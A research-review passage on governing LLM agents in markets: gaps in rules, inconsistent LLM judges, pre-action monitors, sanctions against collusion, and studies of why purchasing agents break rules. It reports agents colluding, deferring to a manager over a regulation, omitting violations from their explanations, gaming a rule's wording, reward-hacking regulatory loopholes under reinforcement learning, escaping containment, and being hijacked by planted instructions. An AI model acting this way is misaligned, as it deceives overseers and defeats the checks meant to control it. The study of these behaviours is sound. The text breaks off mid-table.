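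The fishery rule has such a gap as well. Suppose disease cuts the large fishery's stock from 100 to 60. The cap is still 50, so the agent leaves 10 fish, which grow to 20, and it takes all 20 in the next round, leaving none. The operator could cap the harvest at half the current stock, but then the agent would take 30, the other 30 would double to 60, and the fishery would never recover. A better rule would be to leave at least 50 fish in the water. The agent would then take 10 in the first round and 50 in every round after that.

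With this repair, the operator has to measure the stock before every harvest, whereas it could measure the capacity once and rely on the result for years. The new rule also doesn't cover some cases, such as when the disease is contagious and the best response is to remove the infected fish.

In the American case against Apple, the first court order required the company to let developers link to outside websites. Marar recounts that Apple permitted the links but took 27% of the resulting sales, compared with 30% for sales inside its store. Handling payments themselves typically costs developers more than 3%, so they had nothing to gain by selling outside the store. The courts found Apple in contempt even though it had met the literal terms of the order, because they held that the order implicitly forbade actions meant to defeat its purpose. Enforcing a rule this way requires judging whether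 an action defeats the rule's purpose, and in a market with millions of automated decisions it is tempting to leave that judgment to a language model.

### Can language models interpret rules consistently?

Language models can fill gaps in rules in surprising ways. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to play a robot that operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model decided to lock them in the elevator for their safety.

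He and colleagues then measured how often models disagree. Five open models judged whether chatbot replies complied with 56 principles adapted from those Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that a reply must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the figure was over 85%. Disagreement over the five most disputed principles generally fell when the researchers told all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the text narrowly or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. The operator still has to choose the method, since models that agree on a narrow reading may all be wrong.

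A model may also change its verdict when someone rephrases the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, using nine phrasings for each of 138 cases. The model reached the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and case. Some of the phrasings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that the customer is not covered. GPT-4 was the most stable, with at least seven of its nine verdicts agreeing in 125 of the 138 cases.

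Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. A shop's agent could do this to an automated judge thousands of times an hour, unless the judge's operator standardizes the wording and limits the number of requests.

Those models are now old. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, October 2026) tested six current low-cost models as judges of counselling conversations. It worded each of 12 criteria in four ways: as a plain requirement, as a negative with the same meaning, with a condition, and with an exception equivalent to that condition. When the criteria were in English, the same model gave different verdicts on two equivalent versions in 11–12% of cases, so at least one verdict in each of those cases must be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model run with reasoning for comparison, did so in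 at most about 2% of the constructed English test cases. Stronger models may solve much of the problem, but the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of reasoning.

Repeating the identical request changed the verdicts much less. An operator that asks the same question five times and takes the majority answer may therefore get the same mistake five times. The operator would learn more by asking the question in two equivalent wordings and sending the case to a person if the answers differ.

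Han and Kim's results matter particularly for contextual rules, which consist largely of conditions and exceptions. They measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In constructed cases in Korean, with criteria in English, kappa was 0.89 for plain requirements and 0.73 for conditions or exceptions. In ordinary conversations, it fell only from 0.77 to about 0.74. The larger drop is partly a result of the design, because the researchers built the constructed cases to test the edges of the exceptions. But an agent that wants better terms than it deserves has good reason to look for those edges. In some cases where the client only hinted at the fact that would trigger the exception, one model took the criterion literally in about 90% of its verdicts and another in less than half. The study measures only consistency,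 since it has no human verdicts to compare with, and Claude wrote all the test materials.

A model's verdict on one rule can also depend on which other rules it sees. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 conversations and a simplified version of OpenAI's 57 rules for model behaviour. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw the whole set. Depending on the model, seeing the whole set led to a statistically significant shift in verdicts for between 65% and 79% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency.

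Liao and colleagues also compared each model's verdict on the whole set of rules with its separate verdicts on the individual rules. The two conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of that increase is probably due to the larger number of checks. If a model wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on a single rule, the chance of at least one false alarm in 57 separate checks is about 68%. This can't explain the shift towards leniency on individual rules. That shift isn't necessarily an error, since lawyers also read a clause in light of the clauses around it, but they do so openly and by known principles. Requiring the models to go through the rules one by one reduced conflicts for three models and increased them for two.

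There is also evidence that models grasp more than a rule's wording. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that both the text and the purpose of a rule reliably affected whether a model saw a violation, as they do for people, although changes to the prompt and the rating scale also shifted models' judgments. These judgments seem to be least stable in borderline cases, so an operator could probably use a good current model for clear cases and leave close ones to a person.

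The operator could also let agents consult the judge before they act, using the same model and wording that it will later use to judge their actions. This would make a standard much easier for agents to learn, removing part of the disadvantage that Kaplow identified. But it would also help them find out how close they can get to violating the standard.

### When each kind of rule works better

A single rule for all agents makes sense when their situations are similar, when the relevant facts are hard to check or easy to fake, or when the operator can tolerate a rule that fits some agents poorly. It is also easier to defend against charges of favouritism. A context-dependent rule makes sense when situations differ widely and the operator can easily observe the differences, preferably from its own records rather than the agents' reports. Stock exchanges, for example, can set different price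 bands for different classes of share because they know which share is trading.

Whether to settle a rule's content in advance is a separate decision. An exact rule suits frequent, similar actions, such as price changes, while a standard suits rare or unfamiliar ones. An operator that doesn't yet know enough to write a good rule may start with a standard and later turn the decisions it makes under that standard into a rule, although agents then have to allow for the change.

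An operator that can rarely enforce its rules has a different reason to prefer a standard. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) shows that failing to enforce a rule reveals weakness more clearly than failing to enforce a standard. If the cap is 20 fish and a boat lands 30 without a penalty, its owner learns that the operator probably isn't checking. When the limit is a "reasonable" catch, the owner can't tell whether the operator is weak or considers 30 reasonable, and may stay cautious. This advantage depends on agents remaining uncertain, so it may not last long against software that can test the limit every few minutes and share the results.

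The operator can also combine a global default with a contextual exception. Every boat could have a cap of 20 fish, rising to 50 if its owner proves that the boat works in the large fishery. The agent that benefits from the exception then has to provide the evidence, and an agent that provides none gets the cap that is safe in both fisheries. The remaining risk is forged evidence, but the operator only has to check claims for the higher cap, because an agent in the large fishery that pretends to be in the small one only reduces its own catch.

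## How are rules enforced, and when does enforcement work?

A cap of 20 fish does little if a boat can land 30 without consequence. One way to enforce the cap, called regimentation, is to fit every boat with a net that locks after the twentieth fish, so that nobody can exceed it. Alternatively, the operator can use a sanction, counting the catch at the quay and fining any owner whose boat landed more than 20. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) points out that regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy, while a sanction leaves them free to break the rule but makes them poorer if they do.

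Software that blocks forbidden actions must meet two conditions, according to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026). It must intercept every action the policy covers before the action takes effect, and the facts it relies on must be accurate. In a fishery, for example, locking a boat's net achieves nothing if the boat carries a second net that the operator doesn't know about. A fine can be imposed after the action, so the operator can inspect one landing in ten or wait until several weeks of records show a pattern. But the operator must know who owns the boat, and the owner must have something to lose.

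A mistaken block is also harder to undo than a mistaken fine. If the lock miscounts and stops a boat at 15 fish, the owner loses five fish that day whatever the operator decides later, whereas the operator can refund a fine. But blocking is the better choice when breaking the rule does permanent harm, because no fine will bring the small fishery back if an agent takes all 40 fish.

Sometimes breaking a rule would be right. Dell'Anna and colleagues imagine a 10 km road on which the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes. The speed limit is 15 km/h, and the fine for exceeding it is €10,000. A car that obeys the limit needs 40 minutes, so obeying the rule defeats its purpose. If the operator had regimented the rule by fitting every car with a speed limiter, no car could meet the target. With a fine, drivers can still go faster and pay, and the operator could cut the fine to €5 so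 that more of them do. Raising the limit would be simpler here, but the operator may first have to find out that the limit is wrong. Frequent violations are a useful sign of that. Regimentation prevents violations, so an operator who uses it should at least log blocked attempts.

### Checks before an agent acts

Several experiments measure what happens when software checks an LLM agent's action before it takes effect. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. The agent's instructions include the airline's policy, but the booking tools carry out any well-formed command. The agent can therefore cancel a ticket in violation of the policy and then report success. With GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, 78% of failures were silent in this way, leaving a wrong entry in the database and producing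 no error message.

Reddy and colleagues added four checks in ordinary code. Each reads the proposed command and the booking, then allows the command or refuses it and gives a reason. The agent's success rate over 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

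An audit of the blocked commands found that the cancellation check made nearly all of the correct blocks. It stopped 161 commands, all of them wrong. The baggage check stopped 42, but the correct solution required 40 of those. A faulty check in code repeats its mistake every time, so an operator has to audit each check separately. Even when a check correctly refuses a command, the agent can still fail the task. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

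Part of the gain may also come from the explanation the agent receives with each refusal, since Reddy and colleagues did not test refusals without explanations. They also evaluated the checks on the same tasks they had written them for. Similar checks brought no gain in a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already reject most forbidden commands.

Stronger models need such checks less often, but they still benefit. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a monitor called FORGE on the same benchmark. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, although Gemini's airline score fell slightly.

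Another test applied FORGE to a group of agents that must get a supervisor's approval before looking up drug-safety data. Without the monitor, the agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 runs. With it they made none, as expected if the block works. The more informative result is that they still gave the right answer in all 15 runs. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, because blocked agents then had to ask for approval.

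The drawbacks can be much greater. In a test where attackers planted instructions in texts the agent reads, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's success on legitimate tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. FORGE's guarantee also covers only the channels it monitors, so it doesn't cover, for example, a network connection that the agent's code opens directly. Technical barriers also failed in practice in 2026, when AI agents escaped environments meant to contain them.

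### A market with a ladder of sanctions

Blocking is less useful against collusion, because collusion is a pattern over several rounds and each quantity on its own may be legitimate. In the two-firm, two-product market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the operator therefore relies on sanctions. The experiment compares a regime with no rule against collusion, one with a written prohibition in each prompt, and one with a governance graph, a public file that lists the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them.

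A graph lists the moves a firm can make between statuses. A firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended". A warning costs nothing, fines rise with repeated violations, and a suspended firm must produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire. A firm can also earn a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market looks healthy, and spend it to lower its fine by one level. One program turns public market data into cases, and another applies only the moves in the graph and records each of them. Every round, each firm receives a notice with its status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

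The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. They scored every run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe) by how far the firms' specialization and market shares exceeded the competitive level. A run counts as severe if, for example, one firm devotes more than about 84% of its output to a single product, compared with about 64% at competitive quantities.

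| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The prohibition had no consistent effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played against itself, but the mean tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini firms. The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. If the graph made no difference and each pairing were equally likely to move up or down, the probability of all six moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32.

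The operator's software imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total, but suspended a firm only 12 times. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. Limiting suspensions makes sense in a market with two firms, since suspending one leaves a monopoly. Given the costs and capacity in this market, the remaining firm would earn the most by charging $72.50 and $77.50 for the two products, compared with a competitive price of $63.33.

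### Did the fines do the work?

Besides fines, the governed firms received notices with an instruction to "diversify across commodities" and a count of the rounds in which they had done so. The written prohibition also bans specialization, but it gives firms no feedback on whether their current output is acceptable. None of the three regimes had notices without fines, so the improvement over the prohibition could come from the fines, the feedback or both.

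The firms incurred nearly five fines per run on average, so the notices didn't stop the behaviour by themselves. However, the notices may have made enforcement look stricter than it was. In round 25 of one run, a firm's notice listed its penalty rate as 100% of profits, although the firm had last been fined in round 11. Separating the effect of the notices from that of the fines would take two more regimes, one with notices but no fines and one with fines that the operator doesn't explain.

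Bojja and E (2026), in *Learning to Behave*, made a comparison closer to this. Two Gemini 2.5 agents played a repeated Stackelberg duopoly under five regimes. In this kind of market, one firm commits to a decision and the other responds. Stating a norm without enforcing it had no real effect. Combining the norm with occasional, explained enforcement improved compliance, and the improvement carried over to a new market. But Bojja and E call the improvement only "directional", which usually means that it was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

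The agents behaved fairly well even without governance, with a predation rate (trying to drive a rival out of the market) of only about 13%, so a small improvement would be hard to detect. If that rate is a share of independent decisions, a study would need roughly 1,800 decisions per regime to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%. Bojja and E also found that the agents' behaviour settled early and then persisted, which suggests that enforcement should start at once. In the Cournot experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average.

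It is also unclear how much of the behaviour in that experiment was collusion. The monitor and the final score both measure specialization and market share, so a firm that spreads its output improves its score whether or not buyers pay less. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) reports that firms often split their output into about 80 and 5 units. At that split, each firm earns $1,437.50 a round, slightly less than the $1,444 it would earn under competition. If its rival kept to that split, a firm could earn about $1,703 by making 57.5 and 10 units instead. Collusion normally earns firms more than competition does, so these firms may simply have been producing too much out of habit.

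Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, propose a way to tell whether firms keep prices high through a cartel or because they misunderstand the market. They copy a simulated market while it is running, force one firm in the copy to cut its price, and compare the rival's behavior in the copy and the original. In a real cartel, the rival would punish the cut. When LLMs set prices without further training, only one of the nine cases they examined showed such punishment. Firms that misunderstand the market may need better information more than fines.

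The results may not carry over to larger markets. With two firms, one firm can trip the concentration test by itself, because if it stops making a product, its rival has the whole market for that product. With ten firms, this is less likely and a suspension does less damage, but each firm has many more possible partners to collude with. The firms in the experiment also couldn't talk to each other. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, report that communication strengthened collusive behaviour between two LLM agents that set prices.

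The best enforcement method may depend on the model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tried three kinds of oversight on pairs of pricing agents: recording their decisions, asking them to revise a price once, and vetoing prices. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while the revision request pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under all three. An operator that doesn't know which models its firms use would have trouble choosing a method.

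### How large does a sanction have to be?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give *pS* ≥ Δπ as the condition for deterrence, meaning that the expected sanction must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If a firm gains 20 a round by colluding and the operator detects it with a probability of 0.25, the loss *S* must be at least 80, since 0.25 × 80 = 20.

This assumes that the operator checks every round. If 0.25 is instead the chance of detecting the collusion at some point in a window of five rounds, the firm has gained 100 by the end of the window, and *S* must be at least 400. The paper's definitions mix these two cases, because Δπ is the gain per round while *p* is the probability of a penalty within the monitoring window. Read literally, the formula gives 80, which is right only if the window is one round long. For a window of *L* rounds, the condition should be

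*pS* ≥ *L*Δπ

The paper's definition of *p* therefore supports 400 in this example. This need not be a single fine, since *S* also includes expected losses from suspension.

The difference matters in the Cournot market, where dividing the market completely gains each firm about $356 a round, or about $1,780 over a five-round window. A single fine at the lowest rate, $630, isn't enough to deter this even if detection is certain. A five-round suspension would cost a firm about $7,200 in competitive profits, which is enough if *p* is at least 25%. But the operator granted suspensions so rarely that the firms may have had little reason to expect one.

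The condition also leaves out mistaken fines. If the operator fines an innocent firm with probability *f*, honesty costs *fS* in expected fines, and only the difference between the two risks deters collusion:

(*p* − *f*)*S* ≥ Δπ

With a gain of 20 a round, *p* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.05, the fine *S* has to be 100 instead of 80. If the operator fined innocent and guilty firms equally often, no fine would be large enough to deter violations. A larger fine is therefore a poor substitute for a more accurate monitor.

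All of this assumes that firms weigh sanctions against profits. The agents that settled near 80 and 5 units gained nothing by it, so by the formula, no sanction should have been needed to stop them. The calculated sanction is still a useful minimum for an operator that expects some firms to be run by good profit maximizers, but fines can also affect an LLM agent's reasoning in ways the formula doesn't capture.

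### Reversing the harm

Another option is to reverse the violation. *Restitution Over Deterrence* describes a simulated fishery that LLM agents share with one greedy outsider. The fish were gone within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents. When the agents could vote by majority to return an agent's catch to the water immediately, outcomes improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs in each condition. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well.

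A small example suggests why the timing matters. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar fishery in which the stock *P* that remains after a harvest grows to

*P* + *rP*(1 − *P*/*K*)

where *K* is the most fish that the lake can hold and *r* is the growth rate. Suppose *K* is 100, *r* is 1 and the lake is full. Four agents take 5 fish each and an outsider takes 75, which leaves 5. If the outsider's catch goes straight back, the stock is 80 and grows to 96 by the next round. If it doesn't, the 5 fish grow to about 10, and the four agents' usual catch of 20 would empty the lake. Expelling the outsider at that point doesn't bring back the 75 fish. The others would have to stop fishing for four rounds to get the stock back above 80. The simulation also has a threshold below which the fishery collapses for good, and after that returning the catch is pointless.

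Restitution protects the fish stock even if it deters nobody. In the example, an outsider that could have taken a fair share of 5 still profits from taking 75 unless the vote goes against it at least 93% of the time. But every successful vote saves the stock, so restitution is useful against agents that ignore both social pressure and fines.

It has limits too. The catch must still be available and worth returning, which is easier to arrange with fish in a simulation than with heaters that households have already installed. The nearest equivalent in a market would be a refund to overcharged buyers, but buyers who went without because of the high price would get nothing. The method also depends on a majority that is willing to vote for a penalty and doesn't abuse that power. Three of five agents could agree to confiscate an honest competitor's catch every round. A position paper, *Multi-Agent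 AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, warns of cascades of punishment and failures of repair, and argues that institutions should make sanctions proportional and reversible. Under a voting rule, this could mean limiting how much the majority may take and letting the agent appeal to get it back.

### Sanctions and copied agents

A fine or warning has to be given to someone. This is mostly straightforward for human firms, but a program can copy itself exactly in seconds, and it isn't obvious whether the copy should inherit the original's debts and record. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, show that the answer depends on the market's rules and can't be inferred from the technology. They simulate a market for route planning in which 16 providers each copy their planning software, and compare three ways of treating the copies. The last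 column of the table adds what each treatment would mean for sanctions, which the simulation doesn't test.

| Status of the copy | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | What a sanction can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | The copy | The copy | The copy's own account, which starts with a clean record |
| Licensed capacity | A temporary program with no account | The owner of the original | Nothing, unless the rules make the owner liable |
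| Successor | The original and its copy jointly | Whichever of them does the work | Either of them for shared work, but each has a separate balance |

In all three versions, the software completed the same 64 tasks by the same routes and in the same time, so an operator looking only at the technical record could not tell who owed what to whom. Every task succeeded, so the simulation included no broken promises or unpaid fines.

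If copies count as new suppliers, an agent can escape the ladder of sanctions. In the Cournot market, the first violation brings only a free warning. A firm that could register a fresh copy after each warning would collude until the next warning, register again, and never pay a fine. More generally, an agent that can walk away from its account loses at most what a new one costs. If that cost is *c*, the deterrence condition for checks in every round becomes

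*p* × min(*S*, *c*) ≥ Δπ

With a gain of 20 a round and *p* = 0.25, a fine of 80 is in theory enough to deter collusion. But if an agent can abandon its account instead of paying the fine, and a new account costs only 30, its expected loss is 7.5 and collusion is profitable. The operator could require a deposit of 80 from every new account and hold it after the account closes until the last few rounds have been checked. This would also deter some honest newcomers, particularly small ones.

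Fining a licensed copy is useless, because the temporary program that owes the work has no money and disappears when the task ends. The rules would have to make the owner of the original pay, since the owner also receives the income. A successor shares responsibility for the work with the original but doesn't inherit its balance, so the owner could keep the money with one and let the other take the risks.

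Hadfield and Koh's proposal to tie every agent to a registered person or firm would deal with most of these cases. The operator could add up the violations of all of an owner's agents, however many copies there are, and collect the fines from the owner. If an owner restores an agent from a version saved before a warning, the agent won't remember the warning, but the owner's record will still show it.

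## Why do AI agents obey a rule, break it or find a way around it?

A fine on the owner deters an agent only if the agent takes the owner's loss into account. Some agents seem to weigh the fine against the savings from breaking the rule, while others follow a plain command whatever the penalty. Theories of why people obey the law help sort these cases because they make different predictions about which changes to a rule will affect behavior.

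### Three accounts of compliance

Economists usually start from deterrence, which Gary Becker formalized in 1968. In this account, a person obeys a rule if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it. Raising the fine or the chance of detection should therefore increase compliance, while rewording the rule should have no effect. The condition *pS* ≥ Δπ for the Cournot firms rests on this reasoning.

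The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey a rule mainly because they see the authority behind it as legitimate. If he is right, obedience depends partly on who issues the rule, and people will follow an authority they respect even when they are unlikely to be caught disobeying.

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams emphasize that people learn about social norms from laws, an idea known as expressive law. For example, a ban on smoking in restaurants can work with few inspections because smokers expect other guests to object. On this view, news about what others do should affect compliance even if the penalty stays the same.

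A fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. When daycare centres studied by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents took the fine as the price of extra childcare and no longer felt they were doing anything wrong. Bénabou and Tirole later argued more generally that a weak financial incentive can crowd out a moral one.

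These theories help predict which changes to a prompt will change an AI agent's choices, even if language models don't feel respect or shame.

### A test with purchasing agents

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested these predictions on twelve language models. Each model played a purchasing assistant in a company's Slack workspace, and an employee asked it which of five suppliers to buy printer toner from. Three suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100 and delivered in two or three days. The other two held ISO 14001, an environmental management certificate, but charged $5,200 and $5,800, had slightly worse reviews and took at least a week to deliver.

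The prompt tells the agent to be conscious of costs and includes a note from the legal department about a state regulation on purchases over $1,000. The note had three versions. The imperative version states that the regulation requires certified suppliers. The informational version mentions only that a regulation covers such purchases. The discretionary version adds that following it isn't mandatory. When the prompt didn't mention a regulation, the models chose a certified supplier in at most 8% of trials, so nearly all the certified purchases in the other trials were a response to the note.

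The note also either left out the penalty or gave one of three fines and roughly how likely it was. The cheapest certified supplier costs $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so an agent that only minimizes cost would break the rule whenever the fine times the probability of paying it is less than $2,400.

| Fine | Likelihood given to the agent | Expected fine, on the researchers' assumptions | Probability above which complying is cheaper |
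|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | $480 | None, since the fine only equals the saving |
| $4,800 | "possible" | $2,400 | 50% |
| $7,200 | "likely" | $5,760 | 33% |

The agents saw only the words in the third column, not the detection probabilities they stood for (20%, 50% and 80%). But with the small fine, the exact probability hardly matters, because breaking the rule is cheaper than complying unless detection is certain. With the medium fine, the two cost about the same, and with the large fine, an agent minimising its costs would comply.

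The next table gives the share of trials in which the agent chose a certified supplier, averaged over the twelve models.

| Wording | No fine mentioned | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Informational | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Discretionary | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

### When a fine acts as a price

When the prompt mentioned no fine, the models obeyed the imperative rule almost every time, although a pure cost-minimiser would have ignored it. Adding a small fine made some of them less obedient. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% with the small fine, then rose to 86% with the medium fine and 100% with the large one. Its choices followed the expected cost only when the prompt included a fine, much like the choices of the parents at the daycare centres.

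Most models did not react this way. GPT-OSS-120B and four others stayed at 100% compliance with the small fine. Gemini, Gemma 4 31B (100% to 48%) and GLM 4.7 Flash (83% to 62%) account for about four-fifths of the average fall. Okamoto and colleagues write in their introduction that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models, but their detailed results don't support this. Each combination of model, wording and fine had about 25 trials, so Llama 4 Maverick's fall from 100% to 96% means one trial came out differently.

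Under the discretionary wording, the small fine instead raised the average share of certified purchases from 15% to 34%, and GPT-OSS-120B's share from 0% to 74%. A fine seems to give an agent a reason to comply where it had none, but it can also replace a command that was already working. Neither result fits pure cost-minimising, since the uncertified supplier was still cheaper.

The word for the penalty may matter too. With the medium fine and the informational wording, Gemini chose certified suppliers 64% of the time when the note called the penalty a "fine", 60% when it called it a "surcharge" and 28% when it called it a "charge". The low figure for "charge" fits the price explanation, but the figure for "surcharge" doesn't, because a surcharge is even more plainly a price.

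Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the prompt for models like Gemini. This would make it harder for the agent to predict the consequences of a breach, and the secrecy probably wouldn't last in a market, because a firm that knows the fine can put it in its own agent's instructions. The operator could instead set the expected fine well above what an agent saves by breaking the rule, and publish it. Compliance with the imperative rule was about as high with the large fine as when no fine was mentioned.

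### How much of this was disobedience?

Across all the wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. Some of the noncompliance didn't break the rule, because a third of the combinations used the discretionary wording, which told agents that the rule wasn't mandatory and so left them free to buy from an uncertified supplier. Under the imperative wording alone, the models' average compliance ranged from 77% to 100%.

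The informational wording is a less clear case because it never states what the regulation requires. When an agent chose an uncertified supplier under this wording, the researchers sometimes had the employee reply with a single sentence saying that the regulation requires ISO 14001. Between 67% and 100% of the agents then switched, depending on the model and the fine. Many of them had apparently misread the note or taken it as background.

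The difference between wordings is better evidence about clarity than about legitimacy, which Okamoto and colleagues use it to test. In every version, the note came from the same legal department and concerned the same state regulation, so the authority behind the rule never changed. Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier every time when the regulation "expects" it and 8% of the time when the regulation "recommends" it, with no fine in either case. Many people would also read a recommendation as optional.

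### Managers, deadlines and other offices

Other trials come closer to testing legitimacy, because they set one authority against another. In one trial, the company's procurement director pins a note authorizing the agent to use whichever supplier makes most sense and promising to handle any compliance questions. The researchers combined the note with the informational wording and each level of fine. In 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine, no purchases complied. With the large fine, adding the note cut Grok's compliance from 100% to 0%, while GPT-OSS-120B's stayed at 100%.

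A manager can't waive a state regulation, so if these agents were deferring to authority, they deferred to the wrong one. The same could happen in a market, where each agent reads its firm's instructions alongside the operator's rules. An operator can't assume that agents will follow its rules when the two conflict.

In another version, the board of directors orders departments to cut costs, and to accept a fine where the expected fine is less than the extra cost of complying. With the large fine, this policy favours the certified supplier, because the expected fine exceeds $2,400 at any probability above a third. But average compliance in that case fell from 92% to 29%, and five models complied at most 4% of the time. Those agents broke the board's policy as well as the regulation. They seem to have reacted to the emphasis on cost without doing the calculation, which doesn't fit deterrence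 either.

Deadlines had the strongest effect. With the informational wording and the small fine, no model complied in more than 9% of trials when an employee wrote that the certified suppliers' delivery times were too long. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of the user's request fully restored compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. However, no listed supplier met both the regulation and the deadline. A sensible agent might have declined to choose and referred the matter to the legal department, but the researchers excluded trials in which the agent named no supplier.

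News from another office also affected whether the agents complied. With the small fine and the informational wording, Grok complied in 8% of trials, but this rose to 92% when the employee mentioned that the Austin office had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar order. News that Austin had bought from an uncertified supplier and escaped an audit tended to lower compliance, but the effect was statistically significant in only two models.

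These results are consistent with expressive law, but deterrence predicts them too. An agent that hears about Austin's fine learns that audits happen, and that the fine can be twice the amount in its prompt. A condition that described what the other office bought without mentioning an audit could have separated the two explanations. Under either explanation, publishing penalties may be a cheap way for an operator to make weak enforcement more effective.

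### Did the agents hide their violations?

Okamoto and colleagues classified the explanations in 6,743 trials in which the agent chose an uncertified supplier. Of these explanations, 96% mentioned the regulation. Usually the agent named the rule and recommended the cheaper supplier anyway, for instance because the savings outweighed the fine. The other 4% gave only price, quality or delivery as reasons.

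This openness depends on the situation. In the basic trials, where nobody pressed the agent to save money or hurry, between 7% and 27% of the explanations left out the regulation, depending on the model. When an employee did press the agent, at most 5% left it out, unless the prompt also included the instruction to follow all laws. Some employees mentioned the regulation in their messages, which made it an obvious thing to discuss.

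Mistral Small and Qwen were among the four models that complied most in the basic trials, but they had the highest shares of silent violations over all the trials, at 7.4% and 6.6%. An operator that relies on agents' explanations to find violations would therefore miss more of them with some models than with others, and should check the purchases directly.

### Keeping to the wording and defeating the purpose

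An agent that buys $2,800 of toner from an uncertified supplier violates the imperative rule, which covers only purchases over $1,000. If the agent instead split the order into three purchases of about $933, it would satisfy the rule's wording while still avoiding certified suppliers. This is gaming, and the operator's log would show perfect compliance. The experiment could not have revealed this tactic because the purchasing agents could only name a supplier for the whole order.

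In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) looked directly for gaming by training models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of the outputs that earn a high score. They used SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments. For 32 of these, they took a real regulation and removed the amendments that had closed its known loopholes. They built another 20 around loopholes of their own and rewrote them as rules of invented worlds.

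The model reads the regulation and the scoring method, then writes a plan. A second model turns the plan into actions, works out the consequences and scores them. Nobody tells the first model to look for loopholes. The reward is

*R* = η + *q*

where *q* runs from 0 to 1 and ranks the plan's score within a group of plans. η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. A plan that breaks a ban added during training gets no reward at all. The best legal plan in a group can therefore earn 2 and a mediocre legal one about 1, so training pushes the model away from forbidden plans and towards profitable plans that nobody has forbidden yet.

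One environment uses the American rules on drug patents, under which a patent lawsuit can delay a cheaper generic drug for 30 months. Drug companies used to obtain several such delays in a row, until in 2003 Congress limited them to one per generic application. The model found the tactic of repeated delays early in its training.

Across the 32 real regulations, the trained model found loopholes matching 61% of the amendments. About 91% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. The next table compares it with methods that left the model's weights unchanged but could generate as many plans.

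| Method | Real regulations | Researchers' own loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
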